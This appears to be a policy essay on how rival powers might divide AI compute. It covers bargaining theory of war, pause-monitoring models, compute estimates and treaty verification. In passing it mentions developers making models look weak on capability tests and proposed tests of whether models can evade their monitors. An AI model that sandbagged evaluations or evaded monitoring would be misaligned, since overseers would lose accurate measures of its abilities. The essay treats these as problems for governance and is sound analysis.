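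When both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, the threshold depends on how much a war would destroy. If it would destroy a tenth of everything, bargaining fails when a side's chance of winning shifts by more than 0.1/0.9, or about 11 percentage points, between one opportunity to renegotiate and the next. The rising power could not offer its rival enough to prevent war if that chance were about to shift by 20 points at once, but it might if the shift came in two steps of 10 points, with time for a new deal in between. The same technological change is therefore more dangerous when diplomacy is slower.

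Giving up compute also weakens the giver in the next negotiation. Finland faced this problem in 1939, when Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland. According to Fearon, the Finns refused largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and both countries ended up in a war they had wanted to avoid. Powell shows, however, that a state can keep making small concessions without either side preferring to fight, unless one concession greatly improves the other side's odds of winning a war. Transferring a thousand chips would probably not do that, but transferring enough compute for the other side to automate its AI research might.

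In these models, the risk of war comes from the declining power, because a rising power does best to wait. But *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that Germany and Japan fought the Second World War although they were weak and rising.

Superintelligence would make the commitment problem worse. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay that applies Fearon's argument to AI, estimates a greater than 50% chance that a country that developed superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that other countries could no longer constrain it. The figure is a personal judgement, but the reasoning doesn't depend on it. Such a country could break its earlier promises without consequence. In the two-period example, the declining power's second-period share would fall to zero, and it would gain by attacking unless its losses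 from fighting exceeded 0.4.

### How quickly AI could change the balance

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports in its *Data Insights* series that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew about sixfold in 2023, as companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT, and Epoch AI sees weak signs of a further slowdown. The group also finds that the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

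World totals don't show who is gaining on whom. For a sense of scale, Epoch AI estimates that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at the American company Anthropic and threefold at its competitor OpenAI. If two equal powers grew at those rates, the split between them would move from 50–50 to 57–43 after one year and 64–36 after two. If each power's chance of winning a war equaled its share of compute, which is a crude assumption, the shift would pass Powell's 11 points after about a year and a half. Governments could adjust to that by meeting every six months, but meeting every two years might not be enough.

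Chips are also a poor measure of what their owner can do. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6 times in a year in which raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. If one power's agent capacity grew 4.6 times in a year and its rival's grew 2.6 times, a lead of 3 to 1 in agents would become about 5.3 to 1, even if the division of compute stayed exactly as agreed.

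Better algorithms have a similar effect. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a language model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Part of this drop comes from cheaper and faster hardware. A lead in algorithms also lasts only until the rival learns the method.

AI may also be speeding up the search for such methods. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index of many benchmarks rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about every month. Neither figure proves that AI is speeding up the search, because the faster rise in scores coincided with new training methods and heavy use of agents may not lead to more discoveries. If agents do speed up research, a lead could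 grow substantially between one meeting and the next.

### What equal growth changes

Two powers could keep their shares of compute fixed by growing at the same rate, but the same shares can have different consequences as the totals rise. Suppose one power has 60 units of compute and its rival has 20, and both stocks grow 2.5-fold each year. Some dangerous capability, such as automating AI research, needs 100 units.

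At first neither power has the capability, which requires 100 units of compute. The larger power reaches that level after about 7 months and the smaller after about 21, so the larger has the capability alone for 14 months. Its share of their combined compute stays at 75% throughout. Both powers accepted this division when it gave the larger one a somewhat better model, but now it gives the larger one a capability that the other lacks.

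Faster growth shortens that interval. If better algorithms also cut the compute required by two-thirds each year, and both powers had them, the smaller power would follow after about six and a half months. The leader would then have a shorter lead, and perhaps a stronger motive to use it.

### Li Gan's clock

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) analyses a similar problem during a pause, in which a leader and a follower agree to stop making their AI more capable and inspectors watch for secret work. The capability gap between them stays the same, but their stocks of compute keep growing, so a follower that cheats later will catch up faster.

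In the model, the follower starts six months behind. It progresses through its own research and through diffusion, which is knowledge that reaches it from the leader. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start. If the leader halts, the follower has less to learn from it as the gap shrinks, and must close the last part of the gap through its own research. It therefore takes 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

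Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Research has diminishing returns to compute, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that breaks the pause at the start needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. It needs 8.6 months if it waits until month 12, and 5.7 months if it waits until month 24. The leader has that long to detect the breach and restart its own programme.

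Gan then asks whether both governments would pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. Each gets 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other does not respond in time. If a government is caught cheating in time, both race and it gets 1.0. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%.

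The shorter the time to respond, the more intensive the monitoring has to be to reach that 32%. At the start, monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 0.86, well below the 1.5 that each gains from a pause over a race. By month 24 the loss has risen to 1.80, and both would refuse the monitoring. The loss equals the gain at month 18.9, when the follower needs 6.89 months to catch up.

| Assumption | Last month in which the pause is worth keeping |
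|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research, with checks | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worth starting |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Follower relies half as much on diffusion and more on its own research | 2.5 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader, but is still six months behind and gets nothing by diffusion | Never worth starting |

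Matched safety research helps by making the pause less dangerous. Gan lowers the risk of catastrophe under the pause from 10% to 6.8%, which raises what each side gains from keeping it. The research doesn't slow the follower's catch-up, but both governments are willing to pay for closer monitoring. In the case with cheaper monitoring, the calculation stops applying at month 31.8 of the 36-month pause, because from then on the leader would restart on schedule before a cheat could catch up.

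The direction of these results is more convincing than the dates. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and on control of the future, and chose the cost of monitoring for illustration. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Epoch AI's figures suggest that the assumed growth is reasonable. Doubling every six months means growing fourfold a year, which is between the 2.6 times Epoch AI found for raw compute and the 4.6 times it found for agents. Epoch AI also found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. That is close to Gan's lag, although the comparison covers only one field and is between types of model, not countries.

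Another assumption is that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes its frozen level. But in the same model, if the follower cheats from the start and the leader waits out all 36 months, the leader still reaches the highest level first, in month 39.6. The follower's breakout decides the outcome only if the follower can use its temporary lead to do something irreversible.

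The threat to restart must also be believable. When Gan uses the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than join a race. A race becomes survivable enough for the threat to work only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the pause stops being worth keeping after month 10.4. Even in the main example, an attempt to cheat has a 68% chance of success. Monitoring makes cheating not worth the risk for a government that calculates as Gan assumes, but it would not stop a desperate or reckless one.

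In Powell's model, both sides can foresee and measure a shift in power. In Gan's, the time to respond shrinks even though the visible gap between the two countries' AI stays the same. This happens only because compute grows, so a settlement that fixed the *number* of chips on each side would largely prevent it, but one that fixed each side's *share* of a growing stock would not. Better algorithms could shorten the response time under either settlement.

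This counts against long pauses. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China halt in 2035 and restart in 2040, a pause about three times as long as Gan's main example allows. Powell adds that even when the balance is not shifting, a state may prefer war if the forces needed to deter an attack would cost more in the long run than getting rid of the threat.

### Revising the line

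One remedy is to agree from the start that the division will change. In the two-period example with a war cost of 0.15, keeping the declining power's share at 0.4 fails because the rising power will break the agreement, and cutting it to 0.2 fails because the declining power will attack first. A scheduled cut to 0.3 works. The declining power gets 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 over the two periods, more than the 0.65 it would get from attacking. The rising power gets 0.7 in the second period, also more than the 0.65 it could expect from a war. Any second-period share between 0.25 and 0.35 for the declining power would satisfy both.

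The schedule has to rest on a roughly correct forecast of the powers' relative strength. If the declining power's chance of winning turned out to be 0.1 instead of 0.2, the rising power could expect 0.75 from fighting and would break the revised line too. The two powers could avoid forecasting by tying the shares to some measure of strength, but this would tempt them to inflate the measure, as OPEC members may have inflated their reported oil reserves.

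They could also let the whole agreement expire. Forethought suggests a first deal that covers only the resources likely to be useful within, say, 20 years. It notes that the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable the continent would prove. It adds that the review provision may have persuaded them to sign. But whoever is stronger on the expiry date will get better terms, so both sides have reason to race as the date approaches. If each expects the other to start early, the agreement may collapse well before it expires.

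Revision also weakens the line, because people converge on it expecting it to stay where it is. A division that moves with the balance of power stays within the bargaining range but undermines that expectation. Once negotiators have moved the line from 40% to 37%, the weaker side has reason to doubt that they will stop there, as with Schelling's bargainer who has come down to 49%.

How serious this is depends on how often the division must change. If a war would cost 0.15 and the odds drift by 0.05 a year, a division can stay fixed for about three years before the rising power would gain by breaking it. Governments and companies can still learn a figure that changes every three years and plan around it. If the odds drift by 0.05 a month, the division needs revising every three months. It would then be little more than a running estimate of who was winning, and negotiators would struggle to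 keep up, given that extending the naval limits to cruisers took eight years.

A schedule written into the original agreement should keep the agreed limits more effective than repeated renegotiation would. If each side's limit doubles on 1 January, for example, everyone knows the next limit and has a reason to stop at it. It may be better still to base the settlement on a rule that does not change, such as which data centres belong to whom, and let only the quantities change. Neither arrangement would hold after a sudden, unscheduled jump in power.

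### Compensation and shared models

A rising power can also prevent an attack by giving its rival a larger share early. Suppose war costs only 0.05 in the two-period example and the declining power gets 0.4 in the first period. The declining power can expect 0.75 from attacking, so it needs at least 0.35 in the second period. But the rising power will break any division that leaves its rival more than 0.25, so no second-period share satisfies both sides. If the rising power instead gives its rival 0.5 in the first period and 0.25 in the second, the declining power gets 0.75 in total and gains nothing by attacking. The rising power gets 1.25, more than the 1.15 it could expect from fighting at once.

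Fearon sees the same logic in the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. But chips given as compensation would lose their value faster than a province. If stocks grow 2.5 times a year, chips equal to 10% of today's total will be only 1.6% of the total in two years. Guaranteed access to a share of future compute would hold its value better, but the guarantee is a promise about the future, which brings back the original problem.

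Sharing models gives the weaker side what it would otherwise need more compute to get. Forethought cites a proposal by Goldstein and Salib for the major powers to develop frontier AI jointly. It compares such arrangements to the European Union, whose early members merged some functions partly to make war between them less thinkable. Powers that depended on the same models would have less to gain from breaking the settlement.

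But if the powers share models and then keep working separately, their capabilities will be closer, which makes cheating more dangerous. Gan finds that between two countries with equal AI and equal compute, a pause is never worth starting if a lead of six months' progress would be decisive. If a decisive lead takes 12 months' progress, the pause is worth keeping until month 12.4. Sharing safety research looks more promising, since in Gan's model it makes a pause safer without helping the follower catch up. In practice, some safety research also makes models more useful, so it may be hard to share it without helping the follower catch up.

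*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* suggests making the promise itself believable through better lie detection, to show whether leaders mean to keep the treaties they sign, and through AI systems that would refuse to help their own government disempower other countries. Either would directly address the commitment problem if the other side could check that it worked.

### Agreeing while the winner is uncertain

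Forethought argues that the best time to agree is before anyone knows who will win. In its example, two powers compete for 10,000 units of future resources. The surplus is what remains after each side gets just enough to prefer a deal to the contest.

| Chance that the stronger side wins | Surplus from a deal, as a share of everything |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 95% | 37% |
| 99% | 9% |

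Waiting reduces the surplus on average. If the odds are even today and next year's news will move them to 90–10 in either side's favour, the surplus will fall from 98% to 60%. The side that is behind should be keener to agree early, and if the side ahead wants to hold out, the side behind can offer it a larger share of the surplus to settle now.

Soon after signing, the powers will learn who is ahead, and the leader will then have a strong reason to break the deal. Forethought acknowledges this and proposes that both powers grow in proportion and punish small violations as they occur. For this to work, each must be able to see what the other has, both must care enough about the future, and no single violation can be decisive. Gan's results suggest that the last condition becomes harder to meet as compute grows. So although an early deal gets better terms, it needs the same protection against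 violations as any other.

### The case against a permanent division

In June 1494, about fifteen months after Columbus returned from his first voyage, Spain and Portugal drew a line through the Atlantic and divided the non-Christian lands on either side of it. They had no map of the Americas and did not consult the people who lived there. The line helped the two rivals avoid a quarrel, and it is one reason Brazilians speak Portuguese. A permanent division of compute, or of whatever AI makes valuable, could likewise rest on hasty guesses and bind billions of people who had no part in it.

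The weaker side's consent would not show that the terms were fair. By Forethought's formula, a power with a one-in-five chance of winning would rather accept a guaranteed 7 units out of 10,000 than take that chance. It could therefore rationally give up more than 99.9% of the future, and its descendants would have good reason to resent the bargain.

People may also misjudge what they are giving up. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with high inflation and knew little about shares, so they quickly sold their vouchers for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. Forethought cites this as a warning about private deals over future wealth. It suggests limits on how much anyone can commit in advance and ways to cancel deals that were clearly unwise when made. Governments could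 apply both ideas to a treaty.

Unfair terms could also shorten the peace. In Gan's main example, the two countries expect equal control of the future, and the pause is worth keeping until month 18.9. If the follower expects only 45%, it gains less from the pause and has more reason to cheat, so the pause is worth keeping only until month 10.8. At 40%, the pause is worth keeping until month 2.9, and at 55%, until month 25.7.

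The best argument for a permanent deal is that one power might otherwise take everything, while even a lopsided division leaves more than one government with a say. Forethought thinks early power-sharing between states is the most promising kind of deal for that reason. But this argument only justifies guaranteeing the weaker side a minimum. A settlement could make that minimum permanent and leave everything above it, including the stronger side's advantage, open to revision.

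## What AI powers could divide

Any settlement, permanent or open to revision, has to specify what the powers are dividing, and each side has to know roughly how much of it both sides have at the start.

### Who holds what in late 2026

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the United States had acquired 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022, as 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. In the first half of 2026, the American share of new compute was 78%. China had about 10% of the compute but about 18% of the chips, because it depends more on weaker chips. Epoch AI worked mainly from customs records, which reveal a lot about AI chips because companies package nearly all the advanced ones in Taiwan.

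Analysts add up different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, each equal to the output of one Nvidia H100. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to put the 60 or so largest sites, including some under construction, at about 12 million units, or roughly 27% of the world's AI compute. Three of the top 60 are in China. These figures imply a world total of about 44 million units. If the October shares apply to that total, the United States has about 32 million and China 4.4 million, a ratio of 7.2 to 1.

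A study of one Chinese site shows how uncertain such numbers are. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined an Inner Mongolian campus owned by Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images and estimated how much heat these could remove, which indicates how much electricity the computers inside can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts. Three of them showed signs of running, such as moving fans or a plume of water vapour, but the fourth had not yet shown any.

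Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably in the racks, allowing four months between sale and installation. They estimated that there were about 113,000 working chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7% of the compute of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

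Chinese companies also rent compute abroad. They rent about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and could rent 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to South China Morning Post figures cited by the Russian trade site ServerNews. Adding this year's rented chips to China's total would reduce the American lead from 7.2:1 to about 6:1.

The gap in making chips is wider than the gap in owning them. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each is less powerful. But the United States can't make the most advanced chips alone either, because no country has the full supply chain within its borders, as Aarne and Petrie (2025) note in *Part III* of a series on building treaty safeguards into AI chips.

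### Seven ways to keep a balance

Aarne and Petrie list seven ways in which powers could assure each other that AI will not upset the balance between them:

1. Cap the inputs to training, such as the size of a model, the amount of data or the number of operations.
2. Cap the total compute in each power's data centres.
3. Cap what models can do, as measured by tests.
4. Share access to the leading models.
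5. Give each power a veto over the other's AI projects, for instance through a licence that its chips need to keep working.
6. Move all frontier development into one international project.
7. Limit armed forces to roughly their present size, so that better AI cannot quickly become more drones.

They judge caps on inputs "relatively feasible" because a secure processor attached to the chip could check them. A cap on total compute needs even less technology, since governments could enforce it by tracking chips through the supply chain. Caps on capability are much harder because a developer has a reason to make its model look weak, so the tests would have to work even if the developer cheats.

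The easier caps also constrain the powers less. Under a cap on inputs, algorithms keep improving, and a power with more compute can run more AI research assistants to improve its algorithms faster. A cap on capability would address this, but the power with more compute could still run more copies of an equally good model.

Aarne and Petrie intend a veto to give the weaker side leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology, and they do not expect powers to use it often. They compare it to a less violent version of mutual assured AI malfunction, because a power could switch off a rival's chips instead of launching a missile strike on its data centre.

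The leading state may prefer to offer a narrower promise, which Aarne and Petrie call a sovereignty guarantee. It would keep developing AI but promise not to threaten other states, for example by not building defences that would make their nuclear weapons useless. The weaker side has reason to refuse, because it could be far behind and have little left to bargain with by the time somebody invents a threatening technology that the promise doesn't cover. With a lead of 7 to 1, the United States would probably want to discuss sovereignty, while China would want to discuss balance.

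### Factories, chips and electricity

A quantity is good to divide if rivals can count it, its meaning stays the same, nobody can inflate it before the baseline date, and it has an obvious place to stop. None of the six main candidates meets all four conditions.

| | Can rivals count it? | Does its meaning stay fixed? | Can a power pad it beforehand? | Obvious stopping place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
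| Chip-making capacity | Fairly well | No, chips improve | Only slowly | Being able to make advanced chips or not |
| Stock of chips | Roughly | No, chips and algorithms improve | Yes, by buying early | What each has on its own soil |
| Data-centre power | Fairly well, from satellites | No, chips do more per watt | Yes, with spare cooling | A round number |
| Size of training runs | Only by monitoring chips | No, algorithms improve | Little to gain | A power of ten |
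| Measured capability | Only with access to the models | Until models outgrow the tests | Hiding is the bigger problem | None on a continuous score |
| Access to leading models | Yes, for released models | No, the leading model changes | Little to gain | The same model for both |

A factory for advanced chips takes years to build, so a government could not add one in the weeks before signing an agreement. Countries that can make such chips are also easy to distinguish from those that can't, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty distinguished countries that had exploded a bomb from those that had not. But the two powers could not each keep their own factories, because so much of the industry is in Taiwan. Limiting production would also not change who holds the chips already in use. Aarne and Petrie suggest that governments could deliberately spread the supply chain so that no bloc could make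 chips on its own. Each would then depend on the others for replacements.

Chips already in use are harder to count. The upper estimate for Horinger is almost four times the lower one, and nearly three quarters of the world's compute is outside the 60 or so largest sites. A settlement would also have to choose its unit carefully. A Huawei 910C chip is worth about 0.76 of an H100, and an Nvidia B200 about 2.5. If a treaty froze only the number of chips, an owner who replaced 910Cs with B200s would more than triple its compute without breaking the rule. Counting in H100-equivalents would prevent this but would still miss some of the growth in capacity to run AI agents.

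Electricity is an attractive resource to divide because a building that uses a lot of it must release heat that others can observe. It is also China's strongest area. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, describe a huge expansion of power generation that could help China narrow the gap. Equal limits on electricity might therefore appeal to Beijing. But Huawei's chips are less efficient than Nvidia's, so China would get less compute from the same number of megawatts, and its compute would rise under the same limit as soon as it obtained better chips.

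Estimates of power are also easy to inflate. Cottier and Bye excluded the buildings in one part of the Horinger campus, which look nearly identical to those elsewhere on the site, because they had few cooling towers and so probably held no powerful AI chips. A government that knew its rivals were counting cooling towers could install extra ones before the baseline date.

### The size of a training run

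Governments could limit the number of operations anyone may use to train a model, instead of dividing a stock of compute. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need no permission.

Nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, so the treaty's drafters set these numbers low because they thought a limit set too high could be disastrous. They also noted that several models close to the frontier had used only a little more than the upper threshold. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, had used about 4 × 10^24 operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. They expected better algorithms and data to make a model trained at the limit more capable by the time a treaty took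 effect. Governments could change both numbers during the negotiations or afterwards.

The draft treaty also bans groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10^15 operations a second at full speed and averages half that, a legal, unmonitored cluster of 16 would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 operations, the threshold for needing approval, and about four years to reach 10^24, the threshold for prohibition.

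A much higher threshold would do little to restrain even the weaker power. At the same half speed, Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about a month, if Huawei can make them work together well enough. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 operations. Outsiders had generally assumed that the models took much more compute.

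The next day, backslashN (2026) wrote in a forum thread, *backslashN's Shortform*, that this was very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, since a smaller hidden cluster might now be enough to train a dangerous model. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covered most of its models but perhaps not the strongest, and that the damage depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities turn out to need. The draft treaty's upper threshold is a hundred times lower than 10^26, so it has more room for error than a limit near today's frontier. But it would also require the powers to stop training models of a kind they already have.

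Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of compute that companies use for research on making models more capable. Each company would disclose its share, and an independent auditor would check the figure. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The same percentage could apply to everyone, so rivals would not have to agree on who deserved more chips. But the American stock of compute is about seven times the Chinese one, so the United States could still use about seven times as much for this research.

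### Measured capability

Governments worry about what a rival's AI can do, so a limit on capability would address their concern more directly than a limit on chips. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies use pretraining loss to pace themselves. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Companies would agree on a series of limits and pass each one only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

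In reply, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. The figures below, which Faisal reports, compare the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

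| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A cap on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warns that such a cap could push companies towards smaller pretrained models with more training afterwards, which may be less safe. Each company also measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so rival governments could compare the shapes of their loss curves but could not tell from them who was ahead.

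Training compute has become a weak guide to capability for much the same reason. Kaplan would replace it with three measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the results. Such auditing may suit companies that already accept one government's authority, but between the United States and China it would mean letting a rival's representatives examine unreleased models.

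Tests also stop being useful when models pass them. According to the forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, developers justify releasing models partly by citing limits on their risk, but are running out of benchmarks that could establish those limits. A settlement based on a score would need harder tests every year or two, and each power would have a stake in which ones the testers chose.

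Some advocates of a pause prefer compute for these reasons. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, argue that tests for dangerous abilities miss dangers nobody has thought of, while a count of operations is objective and lets governments act before a model exists. They would still use tests to update the limit. If a model matched the best earlier performance with less compute, an expert panel would lower the limit. This makes technical sense, but it would give rivals a regular occasion to argue about the limit.

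### Access to the leading models

The powers could also divide access to the trained models, without limiting chips or training. A government can easily check whether it has access to a released model, and "the same model for both" is a very obvious point for negotiators to settle on. It is harder to know whether the leader has a better model that it has not released. For example, the most capable system on Anthropic's loss curve was one the company was using internally.

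Access is also easy to take away. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes how Washington and American AI companies moved in November 2026 to cut Chinese firms off from smuggled and rented chips, and from the outputs of American models, which the firms had used to train their own. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting a copy of each leading model on secure chips in the other country, where its owner could not withdraw it. The recipient could use the copy in private but could not extract the model or remove its safeguards. They think ordinary diplomatic pressure is a more likely way to enforce sharing than a rule that keeps a model switched off until its developer has shared it, because such a rule would probably need a trusted third party to hold the copy. The country with the leading model might also charge for access.

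### What a freeze on chips would leave open

If the two powers froze their stocks at the currently estimated 32 million and 4.4 million H100-equivalents, each could still do more with the same chips by improving its software. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) guesses that this progress is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 4.5 each year.

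If every new method reached both powers at once, the smaller one would have the equivalent of 20 million of today's units after a year. After about 16 months, without adding any chips, it would match what the larger one can do now. The larger power would have improved by the same factor, so the ratio would still be 7.2 to 1.

If each power kept its methods secret, the larger one would pull ahead. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55, multiplied by research compute to the power of 0.45. With equally good researchers and 7.2 times the compute, the larger power would progress about 2.4 times as fast. If AI agents did all the research, the larger power would also have 7.2 times the labour, and would progress 7.2 times as fast.

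| After one year, in millions of today's units | Larger power | Smaller power | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software progress | 32 | 4.4 | 7.2 |
| Methods reach both at once | 144 | 20 | 7.2 |
| Secret methods, equal human researchers | 144 | 8.2 | 17 |
| Secret methods, AI agents do the research | 144 | 5.5 | 26 |

The last two rows are exaggerated, because methods leak, companies publish some of them and researchers change jobs. But the direction matters for a settlement, because the larger power could more than double its lead in a year while chip counts stayed frozen. If the smaller power happened to discover a secret method that made its chips 7.2 times as useful, it would catch up, and its rival would see nothing new by satellite.

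The rate of 4.5 is uncertain. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew by a factor of only about 1.9 a year. At that rate, the smaller power would need about three years to reach the larger one's present level. However, they left out reinforcement learning and used at most 10^19 operations, a tiny fraction of what a frontier model needs.

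*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many innovations bring little or no benefit in small training runs but a large benefit in big ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a 2025 paper that attributes most of the apparent progress in pretraining to a handful of such algorithms. If that is right, a power limited to smaller runs would gain less from the same idea. It is also a reason to add a cap on training runs to a freeze on chips, since the cap would deny both powers the gains that appear only at large scale. The draft treaty goes further and restricts some research into AI algorithms.

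### Zero, today's holdings, equality, a number or a date

The forum post *Schelling points in the AGI policy space* applies the idea of focal points to AI policy. It argues that people distort a policy as they pass it on, often to suit themselves, and that only a very simple policy survives, because everyone can tell what it was meant to be. "Shut it all down" is simple enough, but a ban on training above a certain number of operations leaves the number open. If somebody proposes 10^25, a company that wants to use more can ask why the limit isn't 10^26, and the proposer has no particular reason to give.

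A limit of zero, like "no gas" in the Second World War, leaves no amount to negotiate, but the parties still have to define what is banned. Almost nobody proposes destroying every AI chip, and the draft treaty allows people to keep using existing models and to train small ones, so it still needs numerical limits. The leader would also lose the most from a halt.

The reply to the free-variable argument is that people live with arbitrary numbers all the time. Nothing special happens to a car at 50 kilometres an hour, but drivers know the limit and most stay near it. Police enforce speed limits, so arms treaties are a better comparison. The naval powers accepted a limit of 10,000 tons for cruisers, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff date for counting as a nuclear-weapon state, 1 January 1967, has lasted for more than half a century. Once governments had signed, everyone recognised these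 numbers. The post itself allows that a limit on operations could become a focal point in this way.

A limit on operations is harder to maintain than a limit on tonnage because software progress makes it possible to train a more capable model with the same number of operations. If the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of 4.5 each year, governments would have to divide the limit by ten about every 18 months to keep the permitted models at the same level of capability. They could write a schedule into the treaty, from 10^24 to 10^23 and so on, and each step would still be a conspicuous number. But the schedule would hold capability steady only if governments had guessed the rate of progress correctly.

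The United States is unlikely to agree to the most obvious division, equal stocks of compute, because it would have to give up some 27 million H100-equivalents or stop expanding while China's stock grew sevenfold. An equal rule is easier to accept. If neither power may train a model with more than 10^24 operations, both can tell their public that they are bound by the same limit, even though the United States has seven times as many chips to run the trained models.

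A date can mark the baseline for a freeze or the end of a delay. The powers don't have to convert between types of chip to use one, and they share a calendar. Faisal reports that in late November 2026 Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks. Six weeks is as arbitrary as a threshold of 10^25 operations, but a company can announce it without deciding how to measure compute. A rival would still need a way to check that training had not secretly begun.

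Of the five options, only keeping today's holdings requires neither power to give anything up, and "each keeps the compute on its own soil" is a line both can recognise without agreeing on a ratio. Rented chips are a problem, because China would have no claim to the million H100-equivalents that its companies use abroad. A freeze by territory, with one limit on training runs for everybody, would be the easiest combination to propose. Based on the figures above, the powers would have to revisit it within a year or two.

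## How a breach would be detected and punished

A power that installs more chips than it agreed to, or trains a forbidden model, might keep this secret for months, whereas governments around the world knew within hours that Iraq's army had entered Kuwait in 1990. A settlement on compute therefore depends on verification, which means checking that the other party is keeping the agreement. Inspectors would look for different things depending on which quantity the settlement limits, but nearly every method starts with knowing where the chips are.

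Governments have little practice at checking how much compute companies use. The European Union places extra duties on companies that train a model with more than 10^25 operations, but it relies on the companies' own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found no independent technical system for checking such figures in the EU, the United States or Britain.

### What inspectors could use

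Ansari rates 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they are to use. "Currently deployable" means working systems or prototypes exist. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research, while those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype. For "speculative" mechanisms, there is no clear way to build them. The table gives the ratings for the main mechanisms as of April 2026.

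| Method | What it would do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | Count the chips at a site | Deployable |
| Electricity monitoring | Show that a site is doing a lot of computing | Deployable for rough detection |
| Trade records | Trace shipments of chips | Deployable |
| Chip registry | Follow each advanced chip from the factory to its destruction | Near-term |
| Location software | Show roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
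| Counters on chips | Record how many operations a chip performs | Requires R&D |
| Training records | Prove how a developer trained a model | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches on chips | Stop a chip that lacks a valid licence | Requires R&D |
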